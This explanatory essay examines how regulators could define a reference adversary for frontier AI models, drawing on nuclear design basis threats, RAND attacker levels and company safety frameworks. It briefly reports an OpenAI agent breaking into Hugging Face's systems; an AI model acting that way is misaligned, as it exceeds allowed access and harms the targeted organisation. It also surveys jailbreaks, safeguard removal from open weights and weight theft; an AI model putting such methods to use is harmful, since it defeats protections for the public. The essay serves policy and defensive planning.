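# AI-assisted attackers and the reference adversary for frontier AI models

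## What a reference adversary is, and why AI assistance unsettles it

A reference adversary is the attacker that a safety or security rule requires an operator to plan for. The rule describes the attacker's skills, equipment and helpers, and the operator has to show that its defences would hold against such an attacker. US nuclear regulation has contained such a description for more than forty years. Lawmakers and AI companies are now drafting rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and those rules need a reference adversary too. Defining one is difficult because attackers can use AI models as tools, and these keep getting better.

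Suppose a licence requires a model's safeguards (the measures that keep people from misusing or stealing it) to withstand a small skilled team. The regulator interprets this as four specialists working for three months. The developer hires four such people, and the regulator grants the licence after they fail to get past the safeguards. Six months later, a rival company releases a better model, and one person using it can do the work of the four specialists.

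The licence's fixed definition of the attacker now covers a stronger team, because the four specialists can use the new model too, and nobody has tested the safeguards against four specialists with that kind of help. The safeguards should still stop one person whom the model has made as capable as the original four. But far more people can now attempt the original attack, which matters a good deal if the safeguards fail once in every few hundred attempts. The central question in choosing a reference adversary for AI is whether any fixed definition can hold under these conditions.

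### Why a rule against attack needs an attacker

Rules against accidents can do without a reference adversary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard in defining risk as the probability of harm to people, together with its severity. For a machine, engineers can often measure the probability. If a backup pump fails to start once in a thousand tries, and a second, independent pump does the same, both fail together about once in a million. A regulator can set a limit on how often both pumps fail together and check each pump's failure rate against maintenance records.

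This arithmetic fails when there is an attacker. Someone who knows how to disable one pump will disable both, so the regulator can no longer multiply the two probabilities. Attackers also look at the defences before choosing where to strike, so past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. Without a usable failure rate, the regulator has to ask what the attacker can do and whether the defence would stop them.

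Somebody must then decide where the list of attacks stops. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) is the rule that rewrote the US description after the attacks of September 2001. The commission explained that because people can think up attacks without limit, it did not try to cover the worst case. Its staff looks at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. To settle the number of attackers, the staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones. The rule gives no figure for how often an attack might come.

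### The nuclear design basis threat

Nuclear regulators call their reference adversary the design basis threat, meaning the attack that a licensed site must be able to defeat. It has been in US regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (section 73.1 of Title 10) covers two crimes, sabotage that would release radiation and theft of weapons-usable nuclear material. For both, the attackers are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or die. They know which equipment to hit and have inside help, which may be passive (giving information) or active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining the fight). They carry automatic weapons and explosives and can arrive by land or water. The regulation also includes an internal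 threat, vehicle bombs on land and on water, and a cyber attack.

The nuclear definition does not state how many attackers there are. Older versions referred to "several persons" and a "small group", but in 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected these phrases as highly subjective. An AI licence that used the phrase "small skilled team" could face the same objection. The commission instead described four modes of attack, ranging from a single group at one entry point to individuals entering separately, and it keeps the actual number secret. Details such as weapons and ammunition are in restricted guidance documents. The definition is therefore only partly fixed, because the commission can update these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the updates stay within the regulation's wording.

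The commission set the attacker's strength at the largest adversary that one can reasonably expect private guards to defeat. Guards at a private plant generally have access only to weapons that civilians may own, and the commission thought it unreasonable to require a defence that takes military ones. Of the 919 public comments on the draft, about 820 asked for steel barriers or something similar against aircraft. The commission still left out attack by aircraft, because active defence against it takes weapons such as ground-based missiles, but it separately ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a strike. Some commenters suspected that the commission had set the limit because of cost. The commission denied this and added that the law does not let it weigh cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The commenters' unease is still understandable, since restrictions on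 guards' weapons do not make attackers weaker.

The government is responsible for defending against threats beyond the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), section 50.13 of the same title, exempts licence applicants from providing special protection against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". It arose from worries that Cuba might strike plants in Florida. The design basis threat is a different limit, because it concerns what attackers can do, whoever they are and whoever sponsors them. An attack can therefore exceed it without coming from an enemy state.

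Several commenters on the draft 2007 rule wanted a clear boundary between the owner's job and the government's. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to draw one, calling it neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards to keep resisting a force stronger than the one they planned for, though with less and less effect, while outside help arrives. It also kept the option of raising the design basis threat if private guards acquire better means of defence.

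A June 2026 proposal would make nuclear plants' security depend more on how the attacker is defined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would drop many detailed requirements, including the minimum of ten armed responders, and let each plant work out how many it needs against the design basis threat. An error in the description of the attacker could then leave a plant with fewer than ten responders, which the current minimum prevents. Mock attacks on the plants, which the commission has run since 1991, are the check on such errors. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the plants' operators will take over the lead in these drills by 2028, with the commission observing.

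### What attackers want from AI models

The developer of a frontier model must above all protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so many leading developers keep them secret and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

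Developers protect a closed model with layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), check who holds an account, and put security controls around the weights. A red team tests these layers by attacking them with permission, much as the mock attackers do at a nuclear plant. Its members may be people or AI systems.

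Real attackers search for jailbreaks, develop exploits, and try to steal model weights. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so once one person finds it, many others can reuse it. An exploit is a working way to use a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

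Success at one of these makes the others easier. An attacker can use a jailbreak to get a guarded model to help write an exploit, and an exploit can give access to the network where a developer keeps its weights. An attacker who steals the weights no longer needs to jailbreak that model and can use it to write the next exploit. Someone with a capable open-weight model may not need a jailbreak at all. The survey *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats frontier AI both as a tool for attackers and as a target with its own weaknesses.

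### A regulated product that can arm its attackers

A released AI model can directly help people break into its developer's network or defeat the safeguards on that model or another one. Nuclear security has no close counterpart to this, because the electricity a reactor makes doesn't help anyone attack a reactor. Attackers of nuclear plants do improve, which is why the commission reviews the threat periodically and why it added cyber attack to the list in 2007. But those improvements come from outside the industry, so no regulator has had to consider whether licensing one plant would strengthen the people who might attack another.

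A regulator of frontier models would have to ask whether each approval could change the attacker assumed in every earlier licence. Testing is also circular, because a tester needs to know something about the result in order to decide how strong an attacker to simulate. How much a new model helps attackers depends on whether its own safeguards hold. If they do, attackers get only the help that the model gives everybody, but if someone finds a universal jailbreak, they also get the help that the safeguards were meant to block.

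Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually stress a different contrast. Fission takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out, while AI models spread easily once someone releases the weights. That ease of spread makes the feedback harder to undo, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But spread alone would only give more people the same tool, and frontier models also improve each time the regulated industry advances.

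*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that writers on domestic safety rules were quite optimistic that AI regulators could build on proven nuclear frameworks. The borrowings it describes include thresholds for acceptable risk and systems for reporting incidents. These come largely from the part of nuclear regulation that deals with accidents, where failure rates are a useful measure of risk, so the optimism may not apply to deliberate attacks.

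Defenders get new models too, so the feedback need not favour attackers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that automated searches for software flaws could help defence more than offence, provided that defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers can use them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the access lag, the time between a capability first appearing in any model and attackers being able to use it. A long lag gives defenders a head start. If a regulator copied the nuclear test and asked developers to defend against the largest adversary they could reasonably defeat, it would have grounds to ask for more as defensive tools improved.

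Regulators find it hard to keep up with changes in AI safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that traditional licensing may not transfer easily from the nuclear and chemical industries, because best practice in AI safeguards can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to recognise the new best practice. The class of regulated models is also hard to define. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety, but conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

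### Licences, frameworks and codes

Frontier licensing is still mostly a proposal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the US regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as its models, and would have developers make a safety case for a release before development begins. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft bill with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would put into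 law what the Trump administration already does in practice.

A company that writes its own safety framework, or signs a code of practice, has no licence to lose, but it still has to decide which attackers its safeguards should stop, and some companies already have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of the AI company Anthropic, in which a level of protection called ASL-3 guards against misuse and weight theft "by non-state adversaries". This phrase defines the reference adversary by who the attackers are, whereas the nuclear rule defines it by what they can do. Anthropic's definition is likely to age badly, because a criminal gang remains a non-state adversary however good its tools become. Either the company is promising to stop more capable gangs with every new model, or its promise covers only gangs as capable as those that existed when the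 framework was written.

Under the same framework, however, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the overall risk. A competitor's release can therefore make attackers more capable while also weakening the case for a safeguard.

The research group FAR.AI assumes a much weaker attacker in its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, set out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers meet the standard by deploying reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks, so the attacker is in effect someone who uses jailbreaks that already exist. Several frontier models do not yet meet the standard. Which jailbreaks are readily accessible will change, and FAR.AI expects to update the standard, which is now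 at Version 1.0.

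## Describing the attacker: people, money, time, access and tools

Phrases such as "non-state adversary" and "small skilled team" leave out most details about the attacker. A usable definition must specify at least eight: how many people attack, how skilled they are, how much they can spend, how long they have, what access they start with, whether an insider helps them, what they want, and what tools they use. AI assistance greatly changes some of these and barely affects others, so one part of a definition can go out of date while the rest stays sound.

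### What AI assistance does to each attribute

Group size is now a less reliable measure of how much work an attacker can do, because one person can run many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing attackers, with tiers for group size that run from a cluster of up to four people to an institution of a hundred or more. Larger groups can divide the labour, work on several things at once and carry on after a failure. Zhang argues that a lone attacker can do none of this, however technically able, but agents make that doubtful for work at a computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them "without a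 person guiding each step". AI can therefore replace people in digital work, but an attack that involves entering a building still needs someone to go there.

Skill is harder to define, and Zhang splits it into skill at using AI models and knowledge of the harmful subject itself. Models can supply written knowledge more easily than the hands-on knowledge people gain in a laboratory. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only an internet search. Defining an attacker only as a "novice" would not distinguish between these two groups. The trial tested knowledge and involved no laboratory work, which limits what it implies about weapons. This limit is less reassuring for software attacks, because they don't require laboratory work.

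AI assistance changes what an attacker's money buys. Ten thousand dollars might once have paid a freelance programmer for a few weeks, and it can now pay for the computing behind a large number of agents. If the price of such work keeps falling, a budget fixed in dollars will describe a stronger attacker every year. The coding company Magic includes computing in its 2024 policy, which, as Zhang quotes it, describes a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing.

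AI shortens the time an attacker spends working, but mostly not the time spent waiting. An agent may read a large body of code overnight, but the attacker still has to wait for an employee to open a message, or start again when the developer closes an account. A definition should therefore give calendar time and, separately, the number of attempts. Evaluators often count a task as solved if a model succeeds at least once in a fixed number of tries. Zhang asks whether five tries or a hundred better matches the time and money an attacker could sustain, and most company policies give no way to answer.

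Starting access is an assumption about where the attack begins, so AI assistance doesn't change it. The attacker might start with an ordinary paid account, a foothold in the company's network, or no access at all. The choice matters a good deal. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for exempting trusted users from some of its classifiers, so an attacker who obtains a trusted user's account faces fewer safeguards than a member of the public.

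AI assistance also leaves the description of inside help mostly unchanged. A model can draft a persuasive message to an employee, but the definition still has to specify whether any employee cooperates and how far they go. The nuclear rule's distinction between passive and active insiders would carry over well, but it would need to include AI systems, because an agent with network access might help an attacker even if every employee is loyal. Anthropic plans to search its internal logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, and it counts its own AI systems among them.

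AI assistance doesn't change what attackers want, although it can make new aims achievable. The definition needs to include an aim because the aim determines what counts as success. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer needs only one successful jailbreak, while someone who plans to sell access to others needs a jailbreak that keeps working.

The remaining attribute, tools, causes nearly all the changes above. Drafters could once skip it because they could assume that skilled attackers had the usual software. Now the definition should state at least which AI models the attacker has, whether those models' safeguards still work, and how much computing the attacker can use. Zhang's form covers how well attackers handle a model and what equipment they own, but not which models they can get.

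### RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives figures for several of these attributes. It sorts operations to steal model weights into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. The report lists people, money and time for each level, and an operation belongs to a level if it is roughly as capable as one with those resources, or less capable.

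| Level | Typical case | People | Budget | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months |
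| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions | Up to $10 million | One year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

The levels also cover infrastructure, from a hacker's own equipment at OC2 to the resources of a state at the top. The typical cases are illustrations, and where they conflict with the figures, the figures take precedence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) loosens the figures slightly, describing an OC2 attacker as about one to three people.

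None of the five definitions gives the attacker an AI model. RAND lists "AI-specific" attacks, but these are attacks on AI systems, such as copying a model by training another on its answers. RAND's researchers drew on interviews with 32 experts to estimate how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack was for each level of attacker in 2024. They warned that feasibility might change substantially and that new infrastructure could make existing attacks more accessible. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a developer planning for OC3 can leave out defences against those eight. If AI brings even one of them within a criminal syndicate's reach, a developer who followed the definition exactly may have no defence against it.

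An AI-assisted attacker also fits badly on a single scale. Each of RAND's levels includes all the capacities of those below it, and people, money, infrastructure and access are supposed to rise together. One person with good AI agents might do the software work of ten professionals but have only $10,000 and no contacts inside the company. That attacker belongs at OC3 for some attacks and OC2 for others. RAND advises readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust their defences where the threat differs. This is sensible advice for a security team but hard for a regulator to enforce.

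The word "comparable" in RAND's definition of OC3 could let the scale cover AI-assisted attackers, so that one person with AI who achieves what ten professionals would counts as an OC3 operation. This works only if everyone agrees what tools the ten professionals have, which the definition doesn't specify. Ten professionals with the software of 2024 would be a stable benchmark, but one that describes fewer and fewer real teams, while ten with today's models would be much more dangerous.

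The budget figures also need care because, as RAND points out, the full cost of developing an attack can greatly overstate what it costs a state to use it. States build capabilities once and reuse them many times. AI agents may give smaller attackers some of the same advantage, because once somebody has built a working set-up, others can run copies for little more than the price of computing.

### Common Criteria: scoring the attack

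Common Criteria is the international scheme under which governments certify the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Its evaluators come at the problem from the other side. They take a particular attack and score how much it demands of whoever carries it out, which the scheme calls the "attack potential". The scheme's evaluation handbook (the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, version 3.1) gives points for five factors:

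- **Elapsed time**: from 0 for a day or less to 19 for more than six months.
- **Expertise**: 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 if the attack takes experts in several fields.
- **Knowledge of the target**: 0 if public information is enough, rising to 11 for secrets that only a few individuals hold.
- **Window of opportunity**: from 0 for unlimited access to the target to 10 for access that is difficult to get.
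- **Equipment**: 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke and 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment.

Evaluators add up the points to find the attack potential an attacker needs to succeed: below 10 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and above 24 beyond high. They don't score headcount or money separately, and several proficient people working together still count as proficient.

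Suppose evaluators find one way to take over a company's document server. Without AI, an expert needs two months, some restricted documentation, moderately difficult access to the server and specialised software. With a strong model, a proficient person needs a week. The scores below are invented, but the points for each answer come from the handbook.

| Factor | No AI | Model anyone can use | Model with restricted access |
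|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **24 (high)** | **11 (enhanced-basic)** | **18 (moderate)** |

With a model that anyone can use, the points for time, expertise and equipment fall. The points for knowledge of the target don't change, because the model doesn't make the company's documents public. The points for window of opportunity also stay the same in this example, though they could fall if the attacker did more of the work offline and needed less contact with the server.

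The last column depends on how evaluators classify the model. The handbook treats equipment as bespoke if its distribution is controlled, which seems to fit a model that a developer offers only to vetted customers. The attack then scores 18. Once an equally good model is publicly available, the equipment becomes standard and the total drops to 11, even though the server has not changed. If this is the easiest attack, the server's resistance falls from enhanced-basic to basic.

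The scheme gives tools their own line, so an evaluator can see which assumption changed and score the attack again. This makes a definition easier to keep current than it would be with RAND's levels. But the scheme doesn't count how many people could now attempt the attack, so a regulator would have to estimate that separately.

### Whom current rules and company frameworks name

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a "security goal" that specifies which threat actors their security should stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other threat actors the developer expects, so it includes states only if the developer expects them to attack. Developers must also take into account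 at least "the current and expected capabilities of their models" when setting the goal.

That wording accounts for future changes, but only in the developer's own models. A more capable model is more worth stealing, which is a good reason to plan for stronger thieves. But attackers may be using a competitor's model, and the clause doesn't require a developer to consider that. The code's risk tiers have the same focus, since signatories must define them in terms of model capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a change in outside threats can call for new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

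In version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026), Anthropic describes attackers more specifically than in its earlier framework, which referred to "non-state adversaries". For known chemical and biological weapons, it describes individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it describes a well-resourced team, which a footnote defines as something like a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. If AI could automate or dramatically speed up research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry plan for teams backed by top-tier states and for malicious insiders, up to and including a company's chief executive. Anthropic notably does not describe hackers who would misuse a model for cyber attacks, and Zhang found no description of them in version 3.1 either. Anthropic acknowledges "continually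 adaptive attackers" but does not state what AI tools they have.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. By Zhang's count, it also mentions experts, terrorists and professional hackers. Its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, concerns what the model can do largely unaided, so the attacker's skill matters little. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of how it manages serious risks, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

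Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) names "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and well-resourced state actors for cyber attacks. According to Zhang's extracts, the company reasons that the people who would gain the most help with weapons are unlikely to be a substantial threat to its model weights at the level of RAND's OC3. This assumes that a group that needs help with biology probably can't break into a well-defended network either. AI assistance undermines that assumption, because the group can get help with the break-in from another model.

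The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers the widest range of attackers: state and non-state attackers, small cells with low or moderate skill, and well-resourced groups with high skill. One of its cyber scenarios covers software flaws that would take human expert teams a month or more to find. Human experts increasingly work with AI, so a flaw that took them a month to find in 2024 might now take days. Unless the threshold assumes experts without AI, the scenario would no longer cover such a flaw, even though it would be just as dangerous.

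All four companies mention the attacker's tools in one place, the baseline they use to judge how much a model helps an attacker. Each baseline describes an attacker without the model, but the four differ in the tools that attacker has. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons includes the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI for its weapons threshold, and Meta assumes no general-purpose AI. Zhang warns that results built on different assumptions each measure "a delta against a different zero".

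Comparing new models with a fixed point in the past is reasonable, because each one might look harmless if compared only with its slightly weaker predecessor. But this comparison describes an attacker who lacks the new model. The attacker who matters for testing safeguards is trying to get past them today, using whatever other models are available, and the companies' descriptions of attackers don't state which models those are.

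### How a definition changes meaning by itself

As a result, the most common drafting mistake is to specify the attacker's skill and labour but not their tools, as the licence for a "small skilled team" did. Amazon, for example, describes an individual with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft describes a medium-skilled actor with a scientific or technical education. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, comes closer to specifying tools by mentioning fine-tuning and agentic tools. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in the policies that Zhang surveyed.

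Zhang complains that companies leave words like "expert" and "well-resourced" undefined. Better definitions would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because even a novice defined by the exact university courses taken would become more capable with the next model release. Nuclear regulators avoid this by listing the attackers' weapons and vehicles. A design basis threat that described several well-trained people without specifying whether they had rifles or tanks would be inadequate.

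A corrected definition of the "small skilled team" might specify four people with five years' professional experience in software security, working for three calendar months with a budget of $100,000, including computing. They would have ordinary paid accounts and no inside help, and their aim would be to find a universal jailbreak. They could use any AI model on an attached list, with its safeguards working or removed as the list specifies. Most of this definition would keep its meaning for years, though the money would gradually buy more. The list of models, however, could be out of date within weeks.

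## Deciding which AI models the attacker has

The list of models attached to a definition determines the attacker's strength more than any other part. To write the list, the drafter needs to know how attackers get capable models and how long they have to wait for them.

### How attackers get hold of a capable model

The easiest way for an attacker to get access to AI is to open an account with the developer of a closed model. The attacker then has to work within the model's safeguards or find a jailbreak.

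With an open-weight model, the attacker can remove the safeguards instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse requests.

Many attackers wouldn't even need to undo it. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. Anthropic's researchers found its successor, GLM-5.3, no stricter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of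 the time and never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government testers' results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion.

Some developers of open-weight models now try to reduce the hacking ability itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October that it had done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI found in December that the model could attack simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. A drafter should therefore rely on tests of the published model and give little weight to its developer's claims.

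Developers' own staff and vetted customers can often use a stronger or less guarded version of a model than the public gets. An attacker might be one of these people, recruit one, or take over one of their accounts. An attacker who steals the weights has even more freedom. Anyone defining an adversary to plan defenses against weight theft can't assume that the attacker already has the weights being protected, but could assume that the attacker has stolen a competitor's.

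An attacker can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This takes so many queries and so much computing power that companies and states are more likely to do it than criminal gangs. A gang still benefits if a company distils a model and publishes the weights.

A state may have its own model. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, separates the Chinese government's direct use of Chinese models from the spread of those models worldwide. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges all organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so the government could use a company's model before anyone else can download it.

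A reasonable default is to assume that a criminal gang has the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed and the best public closed model with its safeguards on. A definition that covers states should add unpublished models, and one that covers insiders should add any models those insiders can use at work.

### How long attackers have to wait

New capabilities usually appear first in closed models. Attackers who want them without safeguards mostly have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Evaluators estimate this wait by matching a new open-weight model to a closed model that performs similarly, then counting the months between their releases.

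In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to measure how far GLM-5.2, released in June, lagged behind the best models. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, ranging in difficulty from novice level to the level of experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best models of February, a lag of four months. The second kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got about as far on these as a model from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

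The newest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new ranges, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is four months to the release and five to the weights. Five months is the better figure for a definition, because attackers need the weights to remove the safeguards. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while openly available models had become more capable.

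Other estimates of the lag are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cybersecurity benchmarks. The best open-weight model on that index in October was GLM-5.3. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that China's AI ecosystem is seven to eight months behind the US frontier. This figure is less useful to a drafter than test results on hacking because it covers Chinese AI in general and the memo gives it only in passing.

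Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* instead estimates an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026 and a longer lag in cyber.

Open-weight models also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that they trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI built.

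Uneven progress complicates the estimates further. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In its July estimate, AISI matched open-weight models with closed ones from before this jump, and warned that the estimate was not a forecast of whether open-weight models would repeat it. That month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was still far below the leading closed models. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had reached malicious actors, about five months after its announcement.

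All these estimates start from the closed model's release. Rosen and Covino point out that companies typically use their most advanced models internally first, so the access lag from a capability's first appearance is longer. The lag is much shorter for some attackers, because someone with a working jailbreak or a vetted user's password doesn't have to wait for open weights.

A drafter who needs a single number for the attacker's lag behind the frontier could reasonably use five months, with a range of four to eight. But Remler argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, because focusing on rankings leads to complacency when the US lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. A reference adversary should also be judged by what it can do, because an attacker five months behind the frontier in 2026 can do far more than one five months behind in 2024.

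Publishing a model's weights doesn't equip every attacker at once. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most people who want to run their own copy have to rent computing power. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If this also holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model as capable at hacking as Mythos 5 by about mid-2027. A commentary in Lawfare already urges governments to prepare for everyone having such a model on their own computer.

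Attacks that an AI agent runs by itself for weeks would probably spread more slowly among attackers, because they need servers, money and ways to avoid detection as well as a model. States and organised criminals can get these sooner than individuals can, so a definition could reasonably assume that a criminal syndicate can run such attacks before an amateur can.

### Releasing a model in stages

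Developers of closed models try to lengthen the lag by giving defenders access first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic put up $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

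OpenAI has a comparable programme for defenders called Daybreak. It also announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Access is therefore tiered, and a definition of the reference adversary has to specify which tier the attacker has.

The case for staged release is that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they had about five months before a comparable open-weight model arrived. But attackers can still exploit a flaw until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Rosen and Covino think limited access helps only if governments and companies share information quickly enough for timely patching. A published fix can also help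 attackers until users install it, because it shows where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser after its maker had published the fixes but before users received them.

Critics object that staged release shuts out legitimate defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on Astra will block some agencies and businesses from useful security work, and that the safeguards may stop harmless tasks. Z.ai argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this argument, but open-weight models do help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

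Critics also point out that a developer can restrict only its own model, so the head start lasts only until the first capable competitor publishes weights. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for months. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai's safeguards became much harder to enforce once people could download the model. The Lawfare commentary calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting the effort into better defences.

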